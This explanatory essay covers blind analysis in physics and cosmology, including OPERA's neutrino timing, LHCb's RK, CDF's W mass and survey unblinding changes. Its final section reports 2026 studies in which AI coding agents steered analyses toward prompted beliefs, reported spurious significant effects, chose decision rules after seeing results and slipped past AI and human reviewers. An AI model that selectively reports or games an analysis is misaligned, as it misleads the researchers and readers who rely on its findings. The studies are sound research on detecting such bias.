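Cosmologists now often list late changes in an appendix, and some of these changes are planned. To fit a model, analysts need to know how much the measurements should scatter, which depends slightly on the true cosmology. They don't know the true cosmology while blind, so they calculate the scatter for an assumed universe and recalculate it for the best-fitting one after unblinding. A companion paper on galaxy shapes alone, also titled *KiDS-1000 Cosmology* (2020), reports that this moved S8 by less than 0.1 sigma. The *KiDS-Legacy* (2025) team, which analyzed the complete survey, postponed the recalculation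 because it takes a lot of computing, and again found a negligible effect. The recalculation carries little risk of bias because the analysts have no choices to make in it.

Unplanned changes are more revealing. *Sunyaev-Zel'dovich Effect and X-ray Scaling Relations from Weak-Lensing Mass Calibration* (2017) describes the largest in this group. The team used lensing to measure the masses of 32 galaxy clusters found with the South Pole Telescope (SPT). The software that measures galaxy shapes introduces a predictable error in the strength of lensing, and the team had calculated the correction but forgotten to apply it. Two papers on galaxy shapes from the first three years of DES, *Cosmology from Cosmic Shear and Robustness to Modeling Uncertainty* (2021) and *Cosmology from Cosmic Shear and Robustness to Data Calibration* (2021), each have an appendix on what happened after unblinding.

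| Analysis | Change after unblinding | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| SPT clusters, 2017 | Applied the forgotten correction | Masses about 20% higher |
| DES, first year, 2017 | Investigated a high chi-squared after submitting the paper, and fixed a bug in galaxy selection | Changed the reported results; the bug fix raised the density of galaxies by about 2% |
| DES, first three years, 2021 | Replaced the sample of foreground galaxies | S8 moved by 0.3 sigma |
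| DES, first three years, 2021 | Made a fit that uses more of the data a main result | Shifts below 0.3 sigma in simulations |
| DECADE, 2025 | Made the weights in the shape calibration consistent | S8 moved by 0.08 sigma |
| KiDS, complete survey, 2025 | Corrected a typing error that had put uncalibrated shapes into one consistency test | Disagreement in that test fell from 0.3 to 0.15 sigma |
| UNIONS, 2026 | Fixed a bug in the estimated error of the galaxies' distances | Required a new run of the fit |

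The SPT error was much larger than the secret factor that the team had used to hide the cluster masses. The team had no choices to make in correcting it, because the correction factors already existed and the team did not alter them. But at the same time it made two other adjustments, each of which moved the masses by about 1%, and changed how it analysed the X-ray data. The team disclosed these changes and had reasons for them, but they are harder to defend than the correction of the error because they were optional.

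One of the DES changes was an analysis choice rather than a correction. Lensing measurements at small separations on the sky carry a lot of information, but the theory is less certain there, so analysts discard some of them. The team had a second, less cautious rule for what to discard, and after unblinding it decided to present the fit with that rule as one of its main results. The simulations showed that the rule was safe, and the team says it could reasonably have made this choice beforehand. It reported the timing "for transparency". Even so, this is the kind of decision that analysts should make before unblinding.

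The UNIONS team argues that its bug did not undermine its earlier tests, because the team had run the simulations with the faulty quantity set to zero. But that also means the simulations could not have revealed the bug.

Anbajagane and colleagues write that surveys of this generation made few or no changes to their analyses after unblinding. The record mostly supports this for S8, since no change with a published size moved S8 by more than 0.3 sigma. But the record covers only the teams that looked for late errors and reported them. Outside cosmology, LUX added two cuts after removing its fake events, and at least one AI agent has changed a physics analysis after unblinding.

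### Correcting an error after seeing the answer

A freeze prevents analysts from changing their choices to suit the answer. Forgetting a correction isn't a choice, so the error should still be fixed if it is found late. If the SPT team had kept its first result because the analysis was frozen, it would have published masses that it knew were 20% too low.

The objection is that people search harder for errors when they dislike the answer. Suppose theory predicts 0 for some quantity and the true value is 2. A hundred teams measure it, and each has made one unnoticed mistake, which raises the result by 1 for half of the teams and lowers it by 1 for the other half. Ignoring random scatter, 50 teams get 3 and 50 get 1, so the average is 2, which is correct. The teams that got 3 are surprised, check their work, find the mistake and publish 2. The teams that got 1 are close to the prediction, so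 they publish 1. The average is now 1.5. Every correction was valid, but together they moved the field's average toward the theory.

Blind teams can also start looking for errors because their results look wrong. *KiDS+VIKING-450* reports two software errors that its analysts found while still blind, because all three versions of the data gave implausible answers. The matter density came out at about 0.15, half the usual value, and the plots of the allowed parameters lacked their typical curved shape. But only a gross discrepancy prompted the search, and the analysts could not tell whether the real result was slightly above or below Planck's, the comparison most likely to bias them.

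The usual compromise is to publish both the first result and the corrected one. To and colleagues promised beforehand to report the result they got immediately after unblinding and to describe any later analysis in a separate section, though they ended up not needing one. The Irvine group that tested Newton's law followed a similar rule in 1985. In the example of the hundred teams, readers could average the first results to get the correct value of 2, or use a team's corrected result if they wanted the best measurement from a single team.

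Publishing both results works less well when the first is badly wrong, since nobody should use it, though comparing the two still shows how much the correction mattered. Later papers also tend to quote only one number. And publishing both doesn't reveal the mistakes of the 50 teams that were satisfied with their answers and never looked for errors.

To catch those mistakes, a team has to check its work just as thoroughly when it likes the answer. After unblinding, the DECADE team reran many of its consistency tests even though its S8 agreed with Planck's within 1.1 sigma and with the other lensing surveys. It found and corrected the inconsistent weights, a mismatch in its simulations and flaws in its test of the galaxies' distances. The data then passed the distance test by a wider margin, and the final result hardly changed.

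## Where blind analyses still went wrong, and what blinding costs

The DECADE team kept checking after it saw an answer it liked, and found only small faults. Other teams have frozen their analyses, checked them for months and still published results that were wrong or that later measurements contradict. Three of these results looked for a time like new physics: neutrinos travelling faster than light, B mesons decaying to electrons more often than to muons, and a W boson heavier than theory predicts.

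### OPERA's early neutrinos

Neutrinos hardly interact with matter, so CERN, the laboratory near Geneva, could send a beam of them through 730 kilometres of rock to the OPERA detector under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy. Light would cover that distance in about 2.4 milliseconds. In September 2011 the OPERA collaboration announced that its neutrinos had arrived 60.7 nanoseconds sooner than light would have, a six-sigma effect given a statistical uncertainty of 6.9 nanoseconds and a systematic uncertainty of 7.4 nanoseconds.

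The physicists had hidden the result by deliberately using out-of-date values while they developed the analysis. Calculating the travel time required the exact distance and the delay in every cable and device in the timing system, and they used values for these from 2006. Their fit therefore showed neutrinos arriving 1,048.5 nanoseconds early. At the end they put in the current values, which reduced the figure by 987.8 nanoseconds to 60.7.

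One of the current values was wrong. It was the delay in an optical fibre, about 8 kilometres long, that carried the GPS time signal from the surface to the detector's master clock underground. The physicists had measured this delay years earlier, but from 2008 to the end of 2011 the fibre's connector was not fully plugged in, which delayed the signal by about a further 73 nanoseconds. The clock was therefore behind and recorded every neutrino as arriving too early. Its oscillator also ran slightly fast, which made the flight time look longer and hid part of the effect.

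Further tests with the same clock could not reveal the problem. In the autumn of 2011 CERN sent the neutrinos in much shorter pulses, and 20 of them arrived 62.1 ± 3.7 nanoseconds early. That test ruled out a mistake in how the physicists had matched arrival times to the original long pulses, but every arrival time still depended on the loose connector.

The OPERA physicists kept looking for an error because the result was hard to believe. If neutrinos were that much faster than light, neutrinos from a supernova seen in 1987 should have reached Earth about four years before its light, but they arrived only hours before it. After the physicists found the faulty connector, they confirmed its effect with cosmic-ray muons that had passed through both their detector and a neighbouring one. After the correction, the neutrinos arrived 6.5 nanoseconds earlier than light would have, with a total uncertainty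 of about 11 nanoseconds, which is consistent with the speed of light.

A smaller fault might have gone undetected. If the connector had shifted the result by only 10 nanoseconds, the neutrinos' measured speed would have agreed with the speed of light within the uncertainty, and nobody would have had much reason to inspect the fibre.

### Electrons and muons at LHCb

The Standard Model treats electrons and muons alike apart from their masses, so it predicts that B mesons decay to a kaon and two muons as often as to a kaon and two electrons, to within about 1%. The ratio of the first rate to the second is called *R*K. In March 2021 the LHCb collaboration, which studies B mesons at the LHC, reported an *R*K of 0.846 with an uncertainty of about 0.043, which is 3.1 sigma from the prediction. Theorists proposed many new particles to explain the result.

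The physicists fixed their procedure and finished their cross-checks before they looked at the ratio. The blinding was incomplete because the collaboration had published the same central value in 2019, using much the same method on about half as many B mesons, but this did not cause the error.

Electrons are harder to identify in LHCb than muons. Pions and kaons sometimes leave traces that look like an electron's, so B decays that produce them can be mistaken for decays to electrons. This background raises the electron count, the denominator of *R*K, and so lowers the ratio. The 2021 analysis had about 1,640 electron decays and 3,850 muon decays. Its analysts thought they had made the background from misidentified particles negligible.

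The analysts had a strong cross-check, but it was insensitive to this fault. B mesons also decay, much more often, to a kaon and a J/ψ particle, which then turns into two electrons or two muons. Physicists already knew that the electron and muon rates are equal, so the analysts measured their ratio to test how well they understood the detector. They got 0.981 ± 0.020, close enough to 1. But that sample contained hundreds of thousands of electron decays, so a few hundred false ones would not have visibly changed the ratio, whereas they matter a great deal in a sample of 1,640.

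In December 2022 the collaboration published a new analysis of the same data. It required stricter evidence that a particle was an electron, and it used real data to estimate how many misidentified particles remained. *R*K was 0.949, with an uncertainty of about 0.047. The collaboration measured the ratio in two energy ranges for both this decay and a related one, and the four results together agreed with the Standard Model to within 0.2 sigma. The collaboration attributed 0.064 of the rise in *R*K to the stricter identification and 0.038 to the estimate of the remaining misidentified particles. If misidentified particles account for the whole change, roughly 180 of the 1,640 decays counted as electron decays were something else.

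A physicist who saw the ratio throughout would probably have made the same mistake, because the value 0.846 does not indicate pions. An open analysis might even have been worse here, since an exciting result gives people a reason to accept the background estimate that produced it.

### The mass of the W boson

CDF was a detector at Fermilab's Tevatron collider, which shut down in 2011. In April 2022, after a decade of work on about four million W bosons, the CDF collaboration reported a W boson mass of 80,433.5 ± 9.4 MeV. The Standard Model predicts 80,357 ± 6 MeV, almost seven sigma lower.

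The W boson often decays to an electron or muon and a neutrino. The neutrino escapes, so physicists can't add up the energies to get the W's mass. Instead, they simulate how the momentum of the electron or muon would be distributed for many possible masses and choose the mass that fits the data best. The CDF analysts hid the result by adding a random offset of up to 50 MeV in either direction.

CDF's blinding offset was rather small, given the 76.5 MeV gap between its measured value and the prediction. Anyone who saw a displayed mass above 80,407 MeV could have worked out that the unblinded mass was above the prediction, and about three quarters of the possible offsets would have produced such a display. There is no sign that this affected the analysis, and the offset still hid the size of the excess.

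The later measurements disagree with CDF. ATLAS published an improved analysis of its 2011 data, and CMS announced its first measurement in September 2024.

| Source | W mass (MeV) | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Model prediction | 80,357 | 6 |
| LHCb, 2021 | 80,354 | 32 |
| CDF, 2022 | 80,433.5 | 9.4 |
| ATLAS, 2024 | 80,366.5 | 15.9 |
| CMS, 2024 | 80,360.2 | 9.9 |

CMS measured the W mass nearly as precisely as CDF, and their values differ by 73 MeV, or 5.4 sigma if the uncertainties are independent. Both collaborations kept their values hidden until they had fixed their analyses, so at least one careful, blinded measurement is wrong by several times its quoted error. Most physicists suspect CDF's because it disagrees with the others. Before the CMS result, a working group of the collaborations had compared the older measurements under common assumptions about the quarks inside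 the proton. The measurements agreed well without CDF's, but with it included, chance would produce such poor agreement only about 0.5% of the time.

Nobody has found the fault in CDF's measurement of the W boson's mass. CDF's physicists calibrated their momentum measurements on particles of known mass. As a test, they measured the Z boson's mass and got the correct value. Theorists estimated that the older program CDF used to simulate W production could account for at most about 10 MeV of the discrepancy. The collider can't run again, so progress depends on people who still understand the old detector and its data, and on further measurements elsewhere.

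### Why the hidden number cannot reveal a shared fault

A measured value differs from the true one because of random scatter, faults in the instrument, simulation or theory, and any steering by the analysts. Blinding addresses only the steering. Its checks also have a weakness that follows from the algebra of the hidden offset.

Suppose a fault adds *f* to every result and the blinding adds *D*. An analyst who compares two halves of the data sees

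(*x*₁ + *f* + *D*) − (*x*₂ + *f* + *D*) = *x*₁ − *x*₂.

Comparing two parts of the data cancels the blinding offset, as it did for Igor's summer and winter data, but it also cancels any fault that affects both parts equally. OPERA's physicists found no significant difference between day and night or between seasons, because the connector was loose throughout. CDF got compatible masses from electrons and muons, but it had used muon tracks to calibrate both measurements, so an error in that calibration would have shifted both masses.

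An open analyst who compared two halves of the data would also miss the fault. But that analyst could compare the result with the expected value, and the difference would include *f*. A blind analyst can't make this comparison until unblinding. OPERA's physicists had no reason to suspect the hardware until they unblinded their result and saw that it was absurd.

Another measurement can reveal a shared fault if it does not depend on the faulty part. The neighbouring detector had its own clock, and the 2022 LHCb analysis made its own estimate of the misidentified particles. Comparing the separate teams' blinded results in the Muon g-2 experiment would catch a mistake in one team's fit, but not an error in the recorded times, which all the teams used.

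### Golub's objection

In *Blind analysis in Physics experiments* (2023), Golub, a physicist at North Carolina State University, argues that physicists have adopted blind analysis to prevent a bias they may not have. He relies almost entirely on Klein and Roodman's review. Because they concede that their evidence of bias is inconclusive, he considers it overkill to use a method meant to avoid "even the possibility" of bias.

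He also reads their historical evidence differently. When the accepted value of a quantity jumped, its precision usually improved sharply too, which suggests to him that experimenters had switched to a better technique. This is a reasonable explanation of the jumps, and Klein and Roodman acknowledge that faults in shared techniques could explain the rest of the pattern.

Golub's stronger argument is that blinding can severely hinder the search for systematic errors, many of which are unknown when the experiment is planned and emerge only during measurement and analysis. He cites KTeV's early removal of its hidden sign as evidence that hiding the sign was incompatible with a proper study of those errors. He also says the Irvine gravity group, which published its first result alongside a later, improved one, published an analysis it knew to be wrong just because the analysis was blind.

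The KTeV example supports him only in part, because the physicists could stop hiding the sign and still hide the offset. The Irvine example supports him even less, because readers had both results and could see how much the improvements mattered.

Golub's alternative to blinding is integrity. His mentor Gerrold Zacharias used to say that experimental physics was all about "Character". Golub also points to medicine, where double-blind trials did not stop determined companies from biasing what was published, and journals had to require researchers to register trials in advance.

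Klein and Roodman had answered much of this eighteen years earlier. They do not claim that blinding stops people determined to get around it. They are concerned with well-meaning analysts, whose integrity does not protect them because they don't notice their bias. Oser's analyst, who fixes a genuine bug after a strange result, has acted honestly. Trial registration addresses a different problem: companies did not publish results they disliked.

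Perlmutter makes the same case more strongly. In PsyPost's *‘Blind analysis’ could reduce bias in social science, biology research* (2015), he says there is "clear evidence in the literature" that people look for errors mainly when a result surprises them, and that blinding forces them to think about possible errors either way. Klein and Roodman call the evidence circumstantial, and the physics record described so far supports their wording better than his.

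Either side can cite the OPERA case. A surprising answer led the physicists to search for errors and find the loose connector, and Golub wants to protect this kind of search. But blinding had only delayed the search until the answer was known. Perlmutter's concern is with experiments whose faults push the result toward the expected value, because analysts who can see the result then have no surprise to make them look for errors.

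### Time, inspection and unplanned discoveries

Klein and Roodman report that in the experiments they reviewed, blinding slowed the work only because individual analysts checked more carefully before unblinding, but they give no measurements of the delay. They admit that analysts may have to put off some cross-checks until after unblinding. They advise hiding as little as possible, since each additional hidden quantity rules out more checks before unblinding.

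Some designs take more work, such as the three parallel analyses in KiDS and HSC, and a collaboration that requires a vote has to wait for its slowest reviewer. Klein and Roodman consider the review before unblinding a benefit in itself, because it makes a collaboration's ordinary checks more effective.

A more serious drawback, as Klein and Roodman admit, is that blinding can make analysts miss an unplanned discovery. Golub argues against them with one of their own examples, in which Richter's group overlooked a pion decay while working on reducing backgrounds.

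Physicists can reduce this problem by hiding the number of events instead of the events themselves. The Sudbury Neutrino Observatory in Canada did this when it measured neutrinos from the Sun in a tank of heavy water. The experiment counted the neutrons released by one kind of neutrino interaction. Cosmic-ray muons also release neutrons, so the software normally discarded everything recorded in the 20 seconds after a muon. For the second phase, the physicists kept the data from a short interval within those 20 seconds, and the interval's position and length were secret. This added an unknown number of neutrons from muons that looked almost exactly like the signal.

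When events are only added, analysts still know that the real count can't be larger than the one they see, so they might look for lost events if that count seems too low. The physicists therefore also removed an unknown fraction of all the events, between 20% and 40%. Analysts could then examine the events freely without learning anything useful from the total. After they restored the data and repeated the fits, the flux was 4.90 million neutrinos per square centimetre per second, with an uncertainty of roughly 0.4 million, compared with 5.09 million in the first phase.

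Golub also quotes Klein and Roodman's admission that perhaps no blind technique works when people accept or reject events by looking at them one by one. Salting, which means adding fake signal events to the data, partly solves this and was used in LUX and LUX-ZEPLIN. It helps less when nobody knows what the signal should look like, because then nobody can fake it.

In a 2015 Stanford News interview, MacCoun suggests that researchers may analyse the data further after lifting the blind, as long as they report this work as "post-blind" and therefore less credible. An unexpected discovery at this stage would need new data to confirm it.

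### Does blinding change the answers?

MacCoun and Perlmutter addressed their October 2015 proposal in *Nature* to biologists, psychologists and social scientists. They had taught a critical thinking course together at Berkeley, where Perlmutter was surprised to learn that social scientists did not already blind their analyses. He says the method can be as simple as asking a colleague to scramble the group labels in an experiment. For clinical trials, where somebody has to watch for harm to patients, MacCoun suggests that one team monitor the real data while another analyses the blinded version.

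MacCoun and Perlmutter asked funders to offer extra grants for blinding and software companies to build it into statistical packages, but they did not want to make it compulsory. MacCoun also said that researchers should test blinding scientifically like any other "treatment", measuring both its costs and its benefits. So far their claims about the benefits rest on impressions. For example, MacCoun reports that Perlmutter's researchers find that blinding makes them more creative and their work more fun.

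Psychologists have done the closest thing to such a test. *Flexible Yet Fair*, a post on the Bayesian Spectacles blog, describes a data manager who hides the outcome and a separate analyst who designs the analysis, as a key-holder and a physicist would. *Analysis Blinding as a Potential Means to Foster a Productive Collaboration* (Sarafoglou and Hoogeveen, 2025) describes an easy way to do this, in which the data manager shuffles the measured outcomes among the participants and leaves everything else unchanged. The effect disappears, but the analyst can still see how the outcomes are distributed, which answers are missing and who failed the comprehension questions. Unlike a physicist's offset, shuffling also destroys any real relation between the outcome and, say, a participant's age, so the analyst can't check that part of the model.

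The test was part of the Many-Analysts Religion Project, in which 120 teams analysed the same survey of 10,535 people in 24 countries. The organisers randomly assigned 61 teams to preregister an analysis plan before seeing any data. The other 59 wrote their plans using a blinded version of the data. All the teams then received the real data and carried out their plans.

*A Many-Analysts Approach to the Relation Between Religiosity and Well-being*, the organisers' summary on Bayesian Spectacles, reports an estimated 38% chance that a preregistering team departed from its plan, against 20% for a team that used blinded data. Ten of the 11 teams that changed their rules for excluding participants had preregistered, as had 8 of the 9 that changed how they measured religiosity or another explanatory variable. Blinding took about the same amount of work as preregistration.

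This experiment had a clear result, but it measured how well teams kept to their plans, not how close they came to the truth. Teams with blinded data had already seen the missing answers and strange values that make people change plans, so they could allow for them in advance. That would lead to fewer departures from the plan even if nobody was inclined to steer the result. The experiment also had no group that worked with the real data from the start, the practice that blinding is supposed to improve on. It counted only the departures that teams reported themselves.

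The main question also gave teams little room to steer the result. All 99 teams whose results the organisers could put on a common scale found that religious people report higher well-being. The typical effect was small, 0.120 on a scale where 1 would be a perfect relation. Yet only eight of the 99 reported an effect and margin of error that matched another team's. Teams made different reasonable choices and got slightly different numbers, whether or not they could see the answer first.

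Sarafoglou and Hoogeveen suggest giving blinded data to people who may dispute a result. They had taken part in a project that repeated published psychology experiments. The original researchers approved the plans in advance but raised many of their concerns after learning whether their findings had held up. Some of the concerns were right, and the project found coding errors in both the original work and the repeats, but by then everyone judging them knew which side each correction would help. If the original researchers had received the shuffled data and the finished code first, they could have raised the same concerns without seeming to react to the result. Sarafoglou and Hoogeveen have not tested this use of blinding, and they call blinding "not a panacea" because it can't settle disagreements about what counts as a fair repeat.

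Physics has no randomised comparison of blind and unblinded analysis, only two before-and-after cases, Fairbank's fractional charges and Zhang's reanalysis of the Hubble constant. In both, the blind analysis came second, so the comparison can't separate the effect of blinding from that of new data or a new method. A physicist who has seen a result can't repeat the analysis blind, and a collaboration with one dataset and a few expert teams is unlikely to leave half of them unblinded just to test blinding.

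Simulated data would avoid some of these problems, because the organisers would know the true value. They could tell every team that an earlier measurement had found a value one or two sigma away from the true one, let half the teams see their own results as they worked, and compare how far each group's results shifted toward the false value. The trial would have to be large. Suppose each team receives its own simulated dataset, so that unbiased results scatter by one sigma, and seeing its results pulls a team half a sigma toward the earlier value. The difference between the averages of two groups of *n* teams has an uncertainty of √(2/*n*) sigma, so the organisers would need 72 teams in each group to detect the pull at three sigma. That is 144 analyses, more than the religion project collected, even though its teams could analyse the survey on an ordinary computer.

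## How AI agents bend an analysis when they can see the result

A proper trial of blinding would need 144 analyses, which a physics collaboration could hardly afford, but AI agents make analyses cheap. In a 2026 Stanford experiment, an agent fitted 100 statistical models to a dataset in about 15 minutes for $1.68, so 144 such runs would cost about $240. Several groups took advantage of this that year, using data from social science, medicine and finance to study whether agents steer an analysis toward an expected or welcome answer, as human experimenters can.

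### Opposed beliefs and the same data

*The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) reports the Stanford experiment. The agents ran on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, with the Sonnet 4.6 model. They worked on four questions that human researchers disagree about: whether immigration changes public support for the welfare state, whether coffee affects health, whether social media harms teenagers' mental health, and whether the balance between two groups of gut bacteria affects body weight.

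For each question, Miao and colleagues wrote two prompts describing scientists with opposite views. In the immigration prompts, for example, one scientist wanted much tougher immigration laws and the other much looser ones. Both prompts ended with the same instruction to analyse the data rigorously, and neither asked for a particular result.

Each agent worked for ten rounds, and it could see all its earlier results throughout. In each round it fitted ten models, recorded the results and decided what to try next. After the tenth round it chose one of its 100 models as its main finding. Miao and colleagues ran 20 agents for each belief on each question, 160 in total.

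The immigration agents can be compared with people, because 42 research teams with known views had already analysed the same survey data. Each team estimated how much support for welfare changes when immigrants' share of the population rises by one percentage point. Teams on opposite sides of the issue differed by 2.8 points on average, each in the direction of its own view. The agents differed by 2.0 points, or 72% of the human gap.

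To test whether a gap like this reflects two readings of a real but complicated relationship, Miao and colleagues shuffled the immigration figures among countries and years, which destroyed any real link with welfare attitudes. Agents with opposite beliefs still differed by 0.8 points, so their choices alone can produce a gap.

The other three questions gave the same pattern, as did the immigration question when Miao and colleagues switched to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, with GPT-5.4. The gap also remained when they told every agent in advance which quantity to estimate, which suggests that freezing one choice does not remove the gap if many others stay open.

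### The gap opened after the first round

In round 1, agents with opposite beliefs got nearly identical results on all four questions. Their results then moved steadily apart over the next nine rounds, and further apart when each agent picked its main finding. On every question, the models the agents chose matched their stated beliefs better than the average model from round 10 did.

In the logs, two agents studying immigration fitted almost the same simple model and got almost the same slightly negative estimate. The anti-immigration agent recorded it as evidence that immigration reduces support for welfare. The pro-immigration agent wrote that differences between countries were probably distorting the estimate and decided to correct for them in the next round. Either response is reasonable, but each agent questioned a result only when it disagreed with its prompt. Oser's analyst makes the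 same mistake by looking for a bug only after a strange result.

The agents also favoured measures of immigration that tended to support their positions. Models that used the number of immigrants already living in a country tended to give negative estimates, and those that used recent migration tended to give positive ones. The odds of using recent migration were 2.2 times as high for pro-immigration agents as for anti-immigration agents.

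There is good reason to think blinding would help. In round 1 the agents had a stated belief but no earlier results, and the belief had almost no effect. The drift came in later rounds, when they could see how each choice had turned out, and blinding would hide that information.

But this is an inference, because Miao and colleagues did not run any agents with the results hidden. They also prompted the agents to recall their perspective in every round, which could explain part of the drift. The agents had to produce ten new models each round, and once they ran out of standard ones, they might have turned to models that suited their beliefs even without seeing any numbers. Repeating the ten rounds with a hidden plus or minus sign on every estimate, like the one KTeV used for its kaon measurement, would help separate these explanations.

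### Why reviewers did not catch it

Miao and colleagues had a different AI system, Codex with GPT-5.4, review each final analysis for errors serious enough to make the estimate untrustworthy. It passed 137 of the 160 (86%). The gaps reported above include only those analyses. People with doctoral-level training in statistics then reviewed 40 of the analyses without knowing that agents had written them. At least two of the three reviewers passed 31 of the 40, although the reviewers often disagreed.

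The reviewers saw only a summary of the final model, as the reader of a journal article would. That summary doesn't show the 99 models the agent left out, and the chosen model need not contain any errors.

Miao and colleagues therefore propose a statistic called the *m-value*, which measures how unusual a result is among all the reasonable analyses of the same data. They collected 4,392 immigration models that had passed review, including some from agents with no stated belief. The estimates ranged from strongly negative to clearly positive, and 71% were negative. An m-value of 0.05 means that a result is as extreme as the most extreme 5% of these estimates. Of the results the human teams reported, 13.5% were that extreme, which suggests that people had also been selecting analyses.

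The m-value depends on which agents supply the comparison. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich point out in *Inference After Coding Agents* (2026) that adding agents with extreme anti-immigration views would make an extreme negative result look ordinary, without any change to the data or the result.

### Newer models mostly ignored the stated belief

Gunsilius and colleagues also repeated the immigration experiment with the original prompts and a corrected version of the data. With Sonnet 4.6, the results were much the same. Of the anti-immigration agents, 13 of 18 reported a significant negative effect, and 9 of 19 pro-immigration agents reported a significant positive one. With the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, no agent reported a significant result that matched its stated belief, and the average gap almost disappeared.

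Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, which tested Claude Code running Opus 4.7 and Codex running GPT 5.5. They ran each agent on the same immigration question 20 times with a neutral prompt and 20 times with a prompt describing a researcher who believed that immigration strongly reduces support for social policies. For both agents, the average estimate moved from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations, a negligible change away from the researcher's belief. The number of runs that declared the hypothesis supported rose from 2 to 5 of 20 for Claude Code and from 3 to 4 of 20 for Codex, but increases that small could easily be due to chance.

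This contradicts the Stanford result less than it seems. Alizadeh and colleagues compared one belief with no belief, while Miao and colleagues compared two opposite beliefs, which should give a larger gap. Their agents also planned their own work, without ten required rounds and a reminder in each.

Alizadeh and colleagues then tried a blunter prompt, which told the agents to explore defensible approaches and select the results that best matched the hypothesis. Claude Code now declared the hypothesis supported in 18 of 20 runs, but its estimates hardly changed. The share that were significantly negative rose from 19% to 26%, a difference within the uncertainty. Codex declared support in 5 of 20 runs, compared with 3 with the neutral prompt.

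Claude Code changed its verdicts mostly by not stating in advance what would count as support. With the neutral prompt, 11 of its 20 plans stated such a rule, for example that at least four of six estimates had to be negative and significant. With the blunter prompt only 8 did, and at least 10 of the other 12 runs ended in support. One run chose its rule after seeing the results, deciding that 16 of 18 effects in the expected direction were enough. A blind analysis of this kind therefore has to freeze the decision rule as well as the model, as the DES cluster team chose its test of agreement with Planck before unblinding.

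### Beliefs that nobody put in the prompt

A language model may already favour some answers even if the researcher leaves beliefs out of the prompt. In *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, Yang (2026) first asked four models which of several claims were more likely. All four rated alcohol as more likely than COVID-19 vaccination to cause throat cancer. Yang then gave them 20,000 synthetic health records to analyse. The numbers were identical in every version, but the exposure was labelled alcohol, vaccination or "X".

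In these records, the exposure nearly doubled the odds of cancer. Analysts could find this by adjusting for differences between patients that existed before the exposure. Also adjusting for follow-up visits and medication after the exposure was a mistake, and it shrank the estimated effect. Claude Opus 4.8 preferred the mistaken adjustment in 66% of its runs when the exposure was labeled vaccination, and in 6% when it was labeled alcohol. For GLM-5.2 the figures were 72% and 40%, and for Gemini 3.5 Flash 8% and 0%. GPT-5.6 Sol never made the mistake.

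To check whether the agents simply had different ideas about how vaccines and alcohol work, Yang built a second set of records in which the exposure did nothing and the same mistaken adjustment created a false harm. GLM-5.2 now preferred that adjustment in 20% of the alcohol runs and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 12%, but neither preferred it in any vaccination run. Opus 4.8 never chose it. So the adjustment that GLM-5.2 and Gemini preferred depended on the answer it gave, which they could know only by seeing the result.

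The agents' search length also varied with the label. When the exposure was harmful, Opus 4.8 ran about one more command after first fitting the correct model if the exposure was labelled alcohol, and between four and five if it was labelled vaccination. This resembles stopping bias, since Opus 4.8 checked less when the answer fitted what it already thought likely. Yang calls the evidence for this kind of motivated reasoning suggestive, and it is weaker in the other two tasks, on election fraud and military forecasts.

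### Finding effects where there are none

Researchers who use agents also often hope for a significant result, whichever direction it takes. Gunsilius and colleagues simulated 100 trials of a job-support programme with no effect on anything. They asked agents for one compelling and defensible finding, and let them choose the outcome, the follow-up time and the group of participants. A single test fixed in advance should give a p-value below 0.05 by chance in about 5% of such trials. GPT-6-Luna reported a p-value that low in 97 of the 99 trials that ran properly.

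In *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (Liu, 2026), each agent received 700 months of simulated stock returns and eight possible predictors, and had to say whether its forecast would beat the historical average. The instructions did not ask the agents for a positive finding and allowed them to answer no. In 110 samples the returns were unpredictable, but the agents still claimed their forecasts would beat the average in 16% to 44% of them. A standard regression test, corrected for the number of predictors, gave a false positive in 8% of the same samples.

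The table shows how often each agent claimed an effect that did not exist. A dash means that the agent did not take part.

| Agent | Job programme | Stock returns | Stock returns, with a 5% rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% | 34% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74% | – | – |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 88% | 16% | 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | – | 44% | 1% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 98% | – | – |
| Qwen3-32B | – | 35% | – |

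The two tasks measure different things, but GPT-6.1 Sol's rates of 88% and 16% suggest that the request matters a great deal. The rates for stock returns are about what careless testing would produce. An analyst who tested eight independent predictors at the 5% level, and claimed success if any passed, would be wrong 34% of the time (1 − 0.95⁸).

For the last column, Liu added one sentence telling agents to claim success only if they could reject the hypothesis of no predictability at the 5% level after accounting for every model they had tried. False claims almost stopped, but the agents also missed more real effects. When a weak predictor was present, Opus 5.5 claimed success in 45% of samples, down from 74%, and Sol in 6%, down from 59%.

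A sentence in the prompt about earlier research could also change Sol's verdict. In a separate set of samples, Sol claimed success 59% of the time when told that earlier research pointed to a genuine signal, and 19% when told that such signals were very unlikely. Some shift is reasonable because earlier research is evidence, but the data were the same in both cases.

Liu also withheld 360 later months of returns from the agents, much as physicists keep part of their data closed. This did not stop the false claims, because the agents gave their verdicts before anyone used those months. A fixed statistical test on the withheld months gave false positives no more than 5% of the time, but it found only 25% to 28% of the weak real predictors.

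### Measuring how much the result affected the choice

Gunsilius and colleagues studied this selection more closely using data from a well-known 1994 study by the economists David Card and Alan Krueger. The data cover 410 fast-food restaurants in New Jersey and Pennsylvania, before and after New Jersey raised its minimum wage. They ran GPT-6-Luna on 3,000 random subsets of the restaurants, asking for the most statistically compelling result it could justify.

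The reported p-values bunched just below 0.05, which we would not expect if the agents' choices had not depended on the results. The agents could choose, for example, whether to count managers as employees and whether to allow for differences between restaurant chains. They were 2 to 12.6 times as likely to choose an option when it gave the lowest p-value. AI reviewers judged nearly all the analyses sound. The prompt had asked for a compelling result, so the agents were partly following instructions.

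An agent can start again with no memory of its first attempt, which a human analyst can't do. Gunsilius and colleagues use this to correct the p-value:

1. They run the agent once on the full data and save the code for the analysis it chose.
2. They run that code on many random subsets of the data, and separate the subsets where the p-value is at least as low as the original from the rest.
3. They restart the agent on subsets of both kinds, with the original prompt, and count how often it chooses the same analysis.

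If the agent chooses the analysis with probability *a*₁ on the favourable subsets and *a*₀ on the others, an original p-value of *p* becomes

*p a*₁ / (*p a*₁ + (1 − *p*) *a*₀).

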